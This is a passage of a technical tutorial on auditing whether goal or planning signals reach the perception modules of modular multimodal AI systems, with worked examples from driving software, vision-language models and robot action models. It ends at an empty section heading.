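# How to audit whether perception modules receive goal or planning signals in modular multimodal AI systems

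## Perception, planning and goals in modular systems

Many AI systems that work with images, sound or other sensor data separate perception from planning. A perception module turns the data into a description of the scene, which may be a list of objects, a sentence, or a set of internal features for other components. A planner uses that description and a goal to choose what to do. Information has to flow from perception to the planner, but it may also flow the other way, and a diagram of the system may not show this. An auditor tries to find out whether information about the goal or the plan reaches the perception module, and whether it changes the module's output.

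A perception module could receive two kinds of signals from the rest of the system. A goal signal is any information about what the system is trying to achieve, such as an instruction, a question or the name of a target object. A planning signal is any information about what the system intends to do next, such as a route, a subtask or a draft answer. Some systems pass one kind to the perception module and block the other.

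Perception is goal-independent, roughly, if the perception module would describe a scene the same way whatever the system had been told to do. Suppose a household robot's planner has been told to fetch a mug, and its perception module describes the kitchen from a camera image. On the counter are a squat ceramic jar with one handle and a mug half hidden behind a kettle. If the module works from the image alone, its description would be the same had the instruction been to wipe the counter. If the word "mug" also reaches the module, it may list the half-hidden mug that it would otherwise have omitted, or it may mislabel the jar as a mug.

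How the word could get there depends on how engineers have put the robot together. Four arrangements are common.

### Separate components

Driving software provides the clearest example of a deliberate boundary between perception and planning. *Perception Component Design*, a developer document for the open-source driving stack Autoware, lists everything the perception component receives: camera images, laser and radar data, the vehicle's position and motion, maps, and radio messages from equipment such as traffic signals. None of these inputs comes from planning. The component sends the planner information about moving objects, obstacles, blind spots and the state of traffic lights. In a kitchen robot designed this way, the perception module would send the planner the positions of a kettle, a jar and a mug, but would not receive the robot's instructions.

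The overview is incomplete, though. One small program within Autoware's perception software calculates where traffic lights should appear in the camera image, and its documentation lists the vehicle's route as an optional input. According to Autoware, the program considers only the traffic lights on the route if it has one, and otherwise considers every light within a default range of 200 metres that faces the camera at a small enough angle. The route is a planning signal, and when provided, it determines which lights the later stages examine. The program's interface table lists this input, but someone who had read only the high-level design would have concluded that no signals flow from planning back to perception.

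The second arrangement is the caption-then-reason pipeline. One model describes the image in words, and a language model that never receives the image reasons over the description. *PRISM* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks in simulated apartments, provides an optional reference agent that closely resembles the mug-fetching robot. At each step, its perception component maps the current view to a list of visible object types, a memory component merges the list with what the agent has already gathered, and a language model picks one of 21 permitted actions. As defined, the perception component receives the view but not the instruction.

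The perception module here passes the planner a short list of nouns, and the planner cannot recover an object missing from that list. Lim and colleagues measured how missing objects affect success on 45 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the language model. The agent succeeded 74.0% of the time with perfect lists from the simulator, 72.0% when the researchers randomly dropped 20% of the objects, and 64.0% when they dropped 40%. When a model that works from images produced the lists, success fell to 62.0%, which they attributed to systematic errors. The two-point gap between the last two conditions is about one task out of 45, so their order means little, but the drop from 74.0% is harder to dismiss.

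In a pipeline of this kind, one line of a prompt can determine whether the perception module receives the goal. For example, "List the objects in view that could help with fetching a mug" gives the module the goal, whereas "List the objects in view" does not. The diagram of the system looks the same in both cases.

### Some machinery

The other two arrangements put perception and planning inside one neural network, or nearly so, and they need a few terms.

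A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic steps, grouped into layers, whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, which process their input as a sequence of **tokens**. In text, a token is a word or part of one; in an image, it usually corresponds to a small patch. The network receives each token as an **embedding**, a list of numbers that represents it. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. An **encoder** is a network that turns raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into embeddings. In the household-robot model from *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), the encoder turns each camera image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 tokens.

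Each layer then updates the numbers at every token's position. The resulting values are that layer's **activations**, and they are the closest thing such a network has to an intermediate scene description. If the activations for the patch showing the jar change when the instruction mentions a cloth instead of a mug, information about the goal has reached them.

Goal or planning signals can enter a perception module through **attention**. At each layer, the network computes a set of weights for each token over the tokens it can attend to, then adds a weighted mixture of their content to that token's activations. A mask determines which tokens each token can attend to. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) distinguishes three types of mask. Under a bidirectional mask, every token attends to every other token. Under a **causal mask**, each token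 attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A prefix mask allows bidirectional attention within an opening stretch of the sequence and causal attention after it.

The **gradient** measures how much, and in which direction, a small change to each weight would change the network's error. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Because the gradient is calculated backwards through the network, an error in the chosen action can change weights in the much earlier part that processes images. **Fine-tuning** is further training of a network after its main training, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset.

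### One network that sees and answers

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. *RI-Prune* (2026) describes the usual design: a vision encoder, a connector that converts the encoder's output into tokens, and a language model that receives the system prompt, images and question in that order. According to *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025), the language model handles image tokens as if they were text tokens. Perception and planning are stages of one computation in this design, so an auditor has to decide where perception ends. The encoder receives only pixels, though some other encoders also take text. Inside the language model, whether image tokens receive goal or planning signals depends on the attention mask and the order of the inputs.

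With a causal mask, a question that states the goal, such as "Where is the mug?", can affect the activations of the image tokens only if it comes before the image. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured this effect by comparing image activations with those for the image shown alone, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. With the question after the image, the average was 0.91, and they attribute the small shift to the system prompt, which still preceded the image. With the question first, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches.

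Not every VLM applies a causal mask to its image tokens. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a small VLM that robotics researchers have since built on. Its prefix mask lets image tokens attend to the query regardless of the query's position.

### Networks that act

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces robot actions, usually by fine-tuning a VLM and adding a component that generates movements. *π0* (2024) starts from PaliGemma and divides tokens into three blocks. The first contains the images and instruction, the second the robot's joint positions, and the third the actions being generated. Tokens can attend in both directions within a block, but not to later blocks. The word "mug" in the instruction can therefore affect the activations for the jar in the image, but the unfinished reaching movement cannot. Its successor, *π0.5* (2025), extends the two-way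 attention between images and instruction to include the robot's state.

Larchenko and colleagues built on π0.5 but changed which signals can reach the image activations. Their model replaces the written instruction with a learned token for each of 100 tasks, and it tracks which stage of the task the robot has reached. The task token and the images share a two-way attention block, and the mask prevents that block from drawing on the stage. The image activations can therefore receive the goal signal but not this planning signal.

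Models differ in whether the instruction can affect the image activations. *FoMoVLA* (2026) puts the instruction before the image so that the visual representations will depend on it. *VLM4VLA* (2026) runs PaliGemma with the image as prefix and the instruction as a causal suffix, so the instruction cannot affect the image activations. Both this model and π0 use PaliGemma, so an auditor cannot infer the direction of information flow from the name of the underlying VLM.

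Some robots add a separate high-level planner. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes hierarchical designs in which a high-level model receives the images and the instruction and passes down a more specific planning signal, which can be a subtask in words, a path drawn on the image, a picture of the desired result or a motion command. In the mug example, the subtask might be "move the kettle aside". The low-level model receives this signal along with its own images and the robot's state. In the survey's formula, it never receives the original instruction. If the low-level model mixes text and image tokens as π0 does, the planning signal also reaches its image activations.

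The newest variant uses a general-purpose model as the planner. Larchenko and colleagues gave 14 of their 100 tasks to a GPT-6 Astra agent, which controlled the simulated robot through observation and motion tools. On those tasks, the agent satisfied 64% of the goal conditions on average, compared with 11% for their own vision-language-action model (VLA). If an observation tool returns a camera image to such an agent, the model that interprets the image already has the task in its context, so the boundary between perception and planning is again inside a single network.

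### Help and wishful seeing

A goal can improve perception by helping to decide what a description includes, since any description of a scene leaves most of it out. A strip of white ceramic behind a kettle is weak evidence of a mug, hardly worth including in a general inventory of a kitchen, but it is worth reporting to a planner that needs a mug. PaliGemma lets image tokens attend to the query so that more of the network can work on the task from the start, and removing that access clearly lowered average performance. Abhinandan and colleagues found that placing a question before the image moved the activations towards concepts relevant to the question, and that the result was still correct and well localised. However, accuracy fell on four of their five models because the final answer drew too little on a question so far back in the sequence. Repeating the question after the image recovered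 most of the loss, which suggests that the early copy had not harmed perception itself.

A goal can also make a perception module report what someone hoped to find. If an instruction to fetch a mug makes the module quicker to label something a mug, it may report a jar as one, and the planner in a caption-then-reason pipeline can't check the counter for itself. Unlike random misses, which are spread over all the objects in a room, this kind of error affects the object that decides the robot's next action. A description focused on mugs may also leave out the steam from the kettle, so anyone who later consults the log will get an account of the counter biased by the task. Abhinandan and colleagues found a cruder, related problem in LLaVA-1.5, an older VLM. On a test of whether named objects are present, it answered "Yes" to everything when the question came first and scored 50%, against 87%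 when the question came last. They attribute this to how the answer draws on the question, so it is probably not distorted perception, but a planner would receive the same false report either way.

Much of the disagreement is about what a perception module reports when the requested object is absent, such as a mug in a kitchen that has none. If the goal only helps the module search, its description of the kitchen will not include a mug under any instruction. If the module also uses the goal as evidence of what is there, it will report mugs when someone asks for them.

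Psychologists and philosophers have long asked a similar question about the mind. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, argued that perceptual systems are typically "informationally encapsulated", meaning that they lack access to much of what the organism believes and wants. In a familiar illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal to a viewer who knows they are equal or wants to see them that way. Fodor thought encapsulation was useful because "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals". A post on the cognitive-science blog iCog adds that encapsulation is relative, since a system can be closed to one kind of information and open to another. Larchenko and colleagues' image tokens, for example, have access to the task but not to the stage.

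## What it means for a goal to reach perception

An instruction can reach perception in more than one sense. "Fetch a mug" might appear in the perception module's prompt, or it might affect perception only by sending the robot to the kitchen, where the camera films mugs. An auditor needs a claim precise enough that an experiment could contradict it.

Let X be the sensor input, G the goal and Z the perception module's output. Perception is goal-independent if, for every input x, the distribution

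P(Z | do(X = x), do(G = g))

is the same for every goal g. In other words, if an auditor keeps the camera image fixed and changes only the instruction, the module produces the same descriptions with the same probabilities. The definition uses probabilities because many modules are partly random and may describe one image differently on two runs. It works equally well for planning signals, with the plan in place of G.

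The "do" notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that someone sets a quantity to a value by experiment instead of observing cases where it already has that value. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues point out in *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) that setting and observing a value give the same probabilities only if the quantities have no common cause. A robot's goals and its surroundings usually do have a common cause, since people tend to ask for mugs in kitchens.

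### Kitchens and garages

Suppose half of a robot's recorded scenes are kitchens and half are garages. In 90% of scenes, the robot has the usual goal for the room, which is to fetch a mug in a kitchen and a wrench in a garage. The perception module lists objects from the image alone, and each list is enough to identify the room.

Out of 1,000 scenes, 450 are kitchens with the mug goal, 50 are kitchens with the wrench goal, 450 are garages with the wrench goal and 50 are garages with the mug goal. Someone who sees only the module's object lists can guess "mug" for every kitchen and "wrench" for every garage and be right 900 times, even though the module never received a goal.

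Mutual information, I(G;Z), gives the same result in bits by measuring how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Before anyone reads the list, the two goals are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards the odds are 90 to 10, which leaves 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The list therefore supplies about 0.53 bits of information about the goal. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean distinguishes information flow from information sharing. This example is sharing because the list and the goal both carry information about the room.

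Now suppose the auditor takes the same recorded images and assigns each one a goal by tossing a coin. About half the kitchens get the wrench goal. The guesser's accuracy falls to 50% and the mutual information to zero, because the goal no longer depends on the room. Accuracy that stayed well above 50% over many scenes would mean that the goal had affected the lists.

A better statistic may not be enough to extract the answer from the original log. *How else can we define Information Flow* proves that no measure based on observation alone can both guarantee to trace the paths information takes and match causal influence exactly. Such a measure will sometimes show flow along a connection that had no causal influence.

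### When a log hides an influence

An obvious fix is to compare outputs only for the same image. Conditional mutual information, I(G;Z|X), measures how much the output Z reveals about the goal G once the sensor input X is known. For the kitchens and garages it is correctly zero, because the image alone determines the list.

I(G;Z|X) can also be zero when the goal has a strong influence. It cannot exceed H(G|X), the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the image is known. If every kitchen image came with the mug goal, no uncertainty would remain, and the measure would be zero even for a module that added "mug" to every list because the instruction mentioned one. Janzing and colleagues describe the general case, in which one input is a copy of another and the measure is zero however strong the influence.

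In goal-driven robotics datasets, according to *LangForce* (2026), the scene determines the instruction, so H(G|X) is approximately zero. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) attributes this to data collection: each recording contains many camera frames but only one instruction, so most frames appear with only one instruction. *APT* (2026) derives that, in training, a policy that ignores the instruction has only a marginally larger error than one that uses it. All three papers are about a robot's actions, but I(G;Z|X) cannot exceed H(G|X) for any output Z. An auditor who estimated I(G;Z|X) from such data would therefore get a figure near zero whatever the perception module did.

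The goals have to vary for each input. *Potential Conditional Mutual Information* (2017) proposes calculating conditional mutual information under an input distribution fixed in advance instead of the observed one. In an audit, this could mean running every chosen image with every chosen goal and weighting all combinations equally. Then I(G;Z|X) = 0 exactly when each image has the same output distribution under every chosen goal, which is the definition of goal-independence restricted to those images and goals.

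Averaging over images can also hide an influence. Suppose the word "mug" makes a module report mugs more often on cluttered counters and less often on tidy ones, so that the overall rate stays the same. Janzing and colleagues give a minimal example in which an output bit records whether two random input bits differ. Changing one input doesn't affect the output's overall statistics, but it always flips the output when the other input is held fixed.

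### Noninterference

Computer security calls this kind of independence **noninterference**, a term Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They considered a shared computer on which some users handle secrets that others must not learn. Rushby restates the test in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992). A system is secure if, for every sequence of commands, the protected observer gets the same outputs when the commands from users who should have no influence are deleted.

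When this is applied to perception, the goal is the secret command and the planner, which reads the scene description, is the observer. The concern is that the goal will contaminate the scene description, not that the planner will learn the goal. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, note that security researchers use the same formal condition to keep untrusted data away from trusted data. They also prove that a system has interference, under a probabilistic version of the definition, if and only if the secret input has a causal effect on the public output while the other inputs stay fixed. If the goal is the secret input and the camera image is the fixed one, the absence of that effect is goal-independence as defined at the start of this section.

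Clarkson and Schneider (2009) show in *Hyperproperties* that noninterference is not a property of individual runs, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in another. This makes it hard to establish from logs. Suppose a log entry contains an image of a counter, the instruction "fetch a mug" and the output "kettle, mug". The entry doesn't show whether the output depended on the goal. To find out, an auditor would need the module's output for the same image under "wipe the counter", which the log doesn't contain. More entries won't help if each image occurs with only one goal.

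Clarkson and Schneider also give an example that shows why the definition should compare the probabilities of outputs, not just which outputs are possible. A program holds a secret bit and outputs 0, 1 or the secret, choosing among the three with equal probability. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies a policy that considers only possible outputs, yet its output matches the secret two-thirds of the time. Similarly, a perception module might sometimes call the jar a mug under any instruction, but do so far more often when someone has asked for a mug.

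Tschantz and colleagues studied websites such as Google, which they could not restart between trials. An auditor with a copy of the perception module can start each run from the same state. If the module is deterministic, a difference in output between two runs with the same image and different goals is enough to prove that the goal has an influence. If the module is random, the auditor needs repeated runs and a statistical test. Everything other than the goal has to match, including the earlier frames if the module tracks objects over time, because memory left over from a previous goal could otherwise produce the difference.

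It is harder to prove that a goal does not reach perception than to prove that it does. Even if every tested pair agrees, an untested image could still reveal a difference. Tschantz and colleagues prove that, in their setting, no method that relies only on inputs and outputs can establish noninterference with certainty. Knowledge of the system's internals can make stronger conclusions possible. Rushby, for example, derives security for a whole system from conditions on each step.

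### The loop through the world

A robot told to fetch a mug turns towards the counter, and its next camera image shows the counter. The goal has changed the perception module's output by changing the robot's action and therefore the camera image, which is how a working robot should behave.

Clarke (2020) draws the corresponding distinction for people in *Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation*. If a man decides to move his head and then sees something different, his intention has affected his perception only indirectly, by changing what reaches his eyes. If a woman saw a coin as larger because she believed it was valuable, her belief would have affected her perception directly. The definition of goal-independence holds X fixed, so it excludes indirect effects like the man's.

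Rushby offers a way to write the distinction as a policy. His example is an encryption device that receives messages on one side and sends them to the network from the other. The incoming side affects the outgoing side, so plain noninterference would forbid the device from working. The designers want information to pass only through the encryption unit, or through a bypass for the address headers. For a robot, the equivalent policy would allow the goal to affect perception only through the robot's movements and its sensors.

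A live trial can't check that policy on its own. If an auditor gives a robot two goals and lets it drive around, the object lists could differ because the goal reached perception or because the robot's movements changed the images. Tschantz and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when studying Google. Information about a user could pass to an advertiser, whose response then changed the advertisements Google displayed, so an effect in the combined system did not show that Google itself had used the information. Testing perception on recorded input removes this ambiguity because the robot's movements can no longer change the images.

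### Goals that acted earlier

The definition also takes the module's weights as given. Suppose a company trains a module mostly on mug-fetching, and the module comes to report mugs too readily. If it does so under every instruction, it is goal-independent at run time, even though its training goals biased its descriptions. Swapping the instruction will not reveal this bias.

Influence through training therefore needs a separate claim, that the finished module would describe the same images differently if the training goals had been different. Either claim can be true without the other. An auditor can test for influence through training by comparing modules with different training histories, or by examining which errors were used to adjust the perception weights.

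### Four findings

An audit of run-time influence can end in four ways, and reports often blur them.

The strongest evidence that a perception module receives no goal signal is that no path exists to carry one, as between the instruction and the image activations in *VLM4VLA*. This finding covers every image and goal, including untested ones, but it depends on the list of paths being complete, and a design overview like Autoware's can omit one.

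A path may also exist without any measurable effect. For example, the prompt may include the instruction, but the object lists stay the same regardless of its content. *LA4VLA* (2026) reports a similar result for actions. Its test policy received the instruction, but when the researchers removed the paired image, opposite instructions no longer produced clearly separable movements. With the paired images present, an observer could easily have attributed to the instruction an effect that was largely due to the image. The result also shows that an effect can be present on some inputs and almost absent on others, so any report of "no measurable effect" should specify the inputs tested.

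A third possibility is that the goal changes which parts of a scene perception processes. A planned route has this effect in Autoware's traffic-light software. The later stages may classify each light on the route just as they would without it, but the output omits lights that are not on the route. A kitchen robot that crops its image to the counter before running a detector would be another example.

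Finally, the goal may change how the perception module interprets the same data, as when it labels the ceramic jar a mug because someone asked for a mug. Either a change in selection or a change in interpretation violates goal-independence if Z is the complete output. An auditor can often tell them apart by fixing the selection as well as the image, for example by giving the detector the same crop under both goals. If the outputs now agree, the goal affected them through the choice of crop. The distinction is less clear inside a transformer, where attention selects data at every layer and there may be no single crop to fix.

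### Wording the claim

The claim "perception does not depend on the goal" is too vague for an audit report because it omits the module boundary, the goals, the inputs and the size of effect.

Auditors should first define the boundary of the perception module, because where they draw it can reverse the verdict. Burnston and Cohen, in *Perceptual Integration, Modularity, and Cognitive Penetration*, argue that whether an influence counts as external depends on how one divides the system into processes. Clarke goes further and describes a chain of perceptual modules, each closed to beliefs and desires, in which beliefs and desires still alter perception where the modules connect. Driving software can have the same structure. If the route helps determine how an image of a traffic light is cropped, the perception software as a whole depends on the goal, even though the classifier that receives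 the crop may be entirely goal-independent. Auditors should therefore specify in their claim exactly which output they compared.

The claim should also list the goals tested, because a module might give identical results for "fetch a mug" and "fetch a kettle" when both objects are in plain view, and differ only when the instruction names something absent. If the auditor also varied planning signals, the claim should list those separately. Some effects don't depend on what a goal means. For example, a long instruction may cause the software to shrink the image, which may change the output. This counts as influence under the definition, but it isn't wishful seeing. Including goals of equal length helps distinguish the two.

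The inputs need similar care. Results from well-lit kitchens say little about garages, or about kitchens at night.

Noninterference is an all-or-nothing condition, which *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, calls a "qualitative" property. A neural network that mixes image and text will rarely meet it exactly at the level of activations, so a useful claim gives a number for the goal's effect on an output that matters to the planner. The auditor must also decide whether that number describes ordinary use or the worst case, because the average effect over everyday instructions can be tiny even when one rare instruction has a large effect. Janzing and colleagues distinguish mutual information, which reflects the inputs that actually occur, from channel capacity, which reflects the strongest dependence that any choice of inputs could produce.

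With invented figures, a complete claim might read:

> We ran the detector on 2,000 recorded images of well-lit kitchens, with fixed weights and the same starting state each time. We compared the instruction "wipe the counter" with 20 others, each to fetch a different named object. Each fetch instruction changed the share of images in which the detector listed the requested object by at most 2 percentage points, and changed the object list in any way on at most 3% of images.

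The last sentence guards against missing changes that cancel out in the average. The auditor would still have to report how much the lists vary between repeated runs with the same instruction, and how certain the percentages are. But another team could repeat the test and see whether they get a different result, and a buyer who uses the robot in a garage would know that nobody had tested it there.

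## Listing the paths a goal can take into perception

To conclude that no goal signal can reach perception, an auditor needs a list of every path that could carry one. The list also helps with later experiments, because it identifies what to vary and what to hold fixed. Making one takes four steps:

1. Draw the system as a graph, with a node for each component and an arrow for each flow of data.
2. List every input of the perception module, including requests, settings and stored data as well as images.
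3. Follow each input back along the arrows until reaching a sensor, a constant or a person.
4. Mark each input that has the goal or the plan among its **ancestors**, which are all the nodes whose arrows lead to it, directly or through other nodes.

Most robots run in a loop, so in a graph with one node per component, every component becomes an ancestor of every other. Giving each component a separate node for each time step solves this. The auditor can then ask whether the planner at step 3 affects perception at step 4, and by what path.

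The auditor will nearly always find a loop from the robot's movements back to its camera. Vehicle motion data enters driving perception in a similar way. The auditor should list such paths but mark them as running through the world, since they don't violate goal-independence.

### Requests from the planner

The most obvious path is the text of a request. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun et al., 2025) describes a robot arm built much like the mug-fetching robot. Its five perception programs outline objects, classify them, compute grasps, convert pixels to positions and describe spatial relations. The planner calls them only when needed. Each call sends perception a request, which a diagram showing only perception's outputs would omit.

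Some requests have to carry part of the plan. The program for spatial relations handles queries such as whether object A is to the left of or behind object B, so the planner has to name the objects. The classifier uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which can choose the best match from any list of labels. A list from a fixed file carries no goal, but one written by the planner can. If the planner offers only "mug" and "kettle", for example, the classifier can't label the ceramic jar correctly.

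A request without any text can still carry a planning signal, because the planner decides when to send it. The logged replies will therefore describe the scene only at the moments the planner chose.

When the perception module is a vision-language model (VLM), the auditor should read the complete prompt as the model receives it, not just the template, because a slot called "context" could contain anything.

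### Encoders that take text

Ganz, Kittenplon and colleagues (2024), in *Question Aware Vision Transformer for Multimodal Reasoning*, gave existing image encoders access to the question with a method called QA-ViT. The language model's own encoder first turns the question into features, and a small network for each layer converts these to the format of the image features. In the encoder's top layers, attention then runs over both sets together:

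F′ = Attention(concat(F_V, F_Q)), keeping only the image positions

F_VQ = P(F′) + P_g(F′) · tanh(β)

Here F_V and F_Q are the image and question features, P is the layer's original output projection, and P_g is a new one. The learned number β starts at zero, so the new projection takes effect gradually during training.

Training doesn't change the original encoder's weights, so an auditor who compared them with the published version would find a match and might wrongly conclude that the encoder works from pixels alone. A β of zero wouldn't close the path either, because F′ already includes attention to the question, and the first term passes it on.

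The question does seem to help. With one language model, QA-ViT raised the score on VQAv2, a general test of questions about images, from 70.0 to 72.0, and on TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, from 44.7 to 48.7. Ganz and colleagues also trained a control with the same extra parts but a fixed prompt in place of the question. The control gained only 0.1 and 1.1 points, so most of the improvement came from the question rather than the added capacity.

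Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *iGVLM*, use adaptive layer normalisation instead. Ordinary layer normalisation rescales a token's activations to a standard range. The adaptive version also applies a scale and a shift computed from the instruction. For activations h and an instruction embedding c, the usual form is:

AdaLN(h, c) = a(c) ⊙ Norm(h) + b(c)

The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. One embedding represents the whole instruction, so every patch in a layer gets the same scale and shift. For example, "Fetch a mug" might strengthen handle features across the entire image. The text encoder keeps only the first 77 tokens, so a goal stated later in the instruction can't reach the image encoder.

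The model also runs an unmodified copy of the encoder and adds the two outputs:

y = Z(Norm(y_c)) + y_0

The unmodified copy produces y_0 from pixels alone, and the adapted copy produces y_c. Z is a linear layer that starts at zero. If Z stayed at zero, this path would carry no goal signal, unlike the one in QA-ViT.

On MMStar, a benchmark designed to require models to use the image, the average score rose from 30.3 to 34.7 with a 7-billion-parameter language model and from 32.8 to 36.4 with a 13-billion-parameter one. The instruction may not account for the whole gain, because the larger model still scored 35.1 after Liu and colleagues removed the adaptive normalisation.

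They trace the operation to FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), which Perez and colleagues published in 2018. Robotics researchers adopted it early. RT-1, Google's 2022 robot model, used FiLM layers to feed the instruction into its image network.

The goal can also enter just after or just before the encoder. According to Ganz and colleagues, InstructBLIP gives the instruction to the connector between the encoder and the language model. Pix2Struct draws the question as a header on the image, so its image network receives the question even though its only input is a picture.

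### Views chosen by the planner

A planner can influence a perception module without sending it any text, by choosing which images to capture and which detector to run. The planner might turn the camera, zoom in, crop the image or call a mug detector instead of a general object detector. Each of these choices can convey the goal even if the perception module accepts only pixels.

When a goal can affect how an image is cropped, the auditor should record as close to the sensor as possible. If the recording contains the whole frame, the system under test does the cropping during replay, so changing the goal will reveal its effect on the crop. That effect is already fixed in a recording of only the cropped image, so replaying it can't reveal whether the goal influenced the crop.

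Some systems choose many views of an image to answer one question. DyFo, which Liu and colleagues compared with iGVLM, searches an image step by step with the help of outside expert models. It processed 0.49 items per second, compared with 13.5 for a standard VLM. The inventory should include the whole search, because each new view can depend on the question and on what earlier views showed.

The model can also alter its own input image. *ATA* (2026) describes a method for robots that measures how strongly the last input token attends to each part of the image, then uses these weights to fade out the less relevant parts of the original image. That token can draw on the instruction, so the instruction can influence which parts are faded.

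### Settings, memory and feedback

Detectors usually give each object a score and discard those below a threshold. If the half-hidden mug scores 0.42, it would be left off the list at a threshold of 0.5 but included at 0.4. If software lowers the threshold for the object the user requested, the goal changes the list without entering the neural network. A region of interest can have a similar effect, as when Autoware uses the route to select traffic lights.

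The auditor should find out who sets values such as thresholds, and when. A threshold in a configuration file looks like a constant, but an engineer may have written a separate file for each task.

Memory can carry the influence of an old goal into a new task. Suppose the robot is looking for a mug, mislabels the jar as one, and saves that label. When it is next told to wipe the counter, perception may reuse the label.

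Caches inside a model need the same check. *π0* computes the attention keys and values for the images and instruction once, then reuses them in all ten steps of generating a movement. This is harmless because the instruction doesn't change during those steps. If a system kept the cache after the instruction changed, it would start the new task with image activations computed for the old one.

Some designs deliberately send feedback to perception. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) proposes a system in which a reasoning module sends a hypothesis back to the perception modules, which then re-evaluate the input. For example, an expectation about which language someone is speaking could bias how the system processes the sound. A separate controller can use the task to choose which modules run, so the inventory would need an entry for each of these two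 paths. The paper's experiment studied features inside a language model and didn't test this feedback, so it provides no evidence of how strongly the hypotheses would affect perception.

### Token order

In a VLM, the position of the instruction in the prompt can open or close a path. A causal mask adds a number M to the attention score between tokens i and j:

M(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise

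A score of −∞ becomes an attention weight of zero, which blocks the connection, and adding layers doesn't reopen it. In the first layer, an image token at position 50 draws only on positions 1 to 50. In the second, it draws on the new activations at those same positions, none of which contain information from position 51 onwards. The same is true of every later layer.

Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* that visual tokens can't benefit from textual cues later in the instruction. A draft answer can't affect them either, because it comes later still. A system prompt or an earlier turn of the conversation can. For example, if a robot sends a second camera frame in the same conversation, the first question and answer come before that frame and can affect its visual tokens.

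Placing the image before the question shields only the image tokens from the question. If the perception module's output is a caption or a list of objects, the model writes it after the question, so the question can influence what it writes. An auditor could therefore find an open path to the object list even when the path to the image tokens is closed.

Abhinandan and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into words from its vocabulary, to examine the image tokens under each order. In one example, the question was whether an adult was chasing a child. Some patches decoded to "boy" and "running" when the question came after the image, but to "ahead" and "chase" when it came first. Adding a second copy of the question after the image did not change the image activations, as expected given the mask.

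On NaturalBench, a demanding test that scores questions in groups, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with it last. The answer's attention to the question peaked at 0.068 when the question came first, farther from the answer, and at 0.148 when it came last. The attention figures come from 150 questions chosen because the model got them right only with the question last, so they may not apply to ordinary prompts.

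In a second experiment, which avoided that selection, Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the answer's direct attention to the question on 250 yes/no items. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points when the question came last and didn't fall when it came first. Blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points when the question came first and didn't lower it when the question came last. The answer therefore drew on different parts of the prompt in the two orders, so an auditor can't conclude from a drop in accuracy after moving the question that the goal has damaged perception.

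Prompt order determines whether image tokens can attend to goal text only if the attention mask is causal. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* changed the mask so that image tokens could attend to later text. The model's TextVQA score rose from 32.0 to 38.5 with the same prompt order and no further training. Auditors should therefore check the mask in the code that actually runs.

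The word "bidirectional" can also mislead. In Gemma-3, image tokens attend to each other in both directions, but this alone doesn't let them attend to a question placed after the image.

### Masks in robot models

Many vision-language-action models (VLAs), including π0, π0.5 and *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026), let images and instructions attend to each other. Pelican is built on Qwen3-VL, whose language model processes image tokens causally in Abhinandan and colleagues' experiments. As with PaliGemma, the attention mask depends on the robot model built on top of the vision-language model.

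*STVLA* (2026) has two sets of perception tokens, and the goal can reach only one of them. The ordinary image tokens share a two-way attention block with the instruction and the robot's state, which exposes them to the goal. The spatial tokens come from a frozen network that processes recent camera frames, and they attend only to each other. Auditors therefore have to specify which tokens a claim about this model covers.

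OpenVLA, a widely used open model, appears to keep the instruction out of its image tokens. *AVA-VLA* (2025) describes its input as image tokens joined with language tokens, and *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) describes VLAs in general as placing image tokens first under a causal mask, which prevents them from attending to the instruction that follows. But *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025) reports that the OpenVLA-OFT variant uses bidirectional attention. If that applies to the whole sequence, the fine-tuned model has a path from the instruction to the image tokens that the original lacked.

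Planning signals are easier to keep out of perception. According to *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026), image and language tokens never attend to action tokens in π0 or π0.5. *OmniVLA-RL* (2026) blocks the same path so that noise from unfinished actions can't degrade its understanding of the scene. *VLAFlow* (2026) prevents the tokens that predict the future from attending to action tokens, because they could use the actions as a shortcut. All three masks apply to actions the model is still generating, so they wouldn't stop a high-level planner from writing "move the kettle aside" where the instruction normally goes.

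Limiting a downstream module's access to the instruction does not necessarily keep the instruction out of perception. GR00T N1.7, a robot model from NVIDIA, has a separate module that generates actions. By default, this module attends to the language tokens only in every fourth of its cross-attention layers, according to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026). That limits what the action module receives directly, but the image tokens may already contain information from the instruction.

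### Checking the list without running experiments

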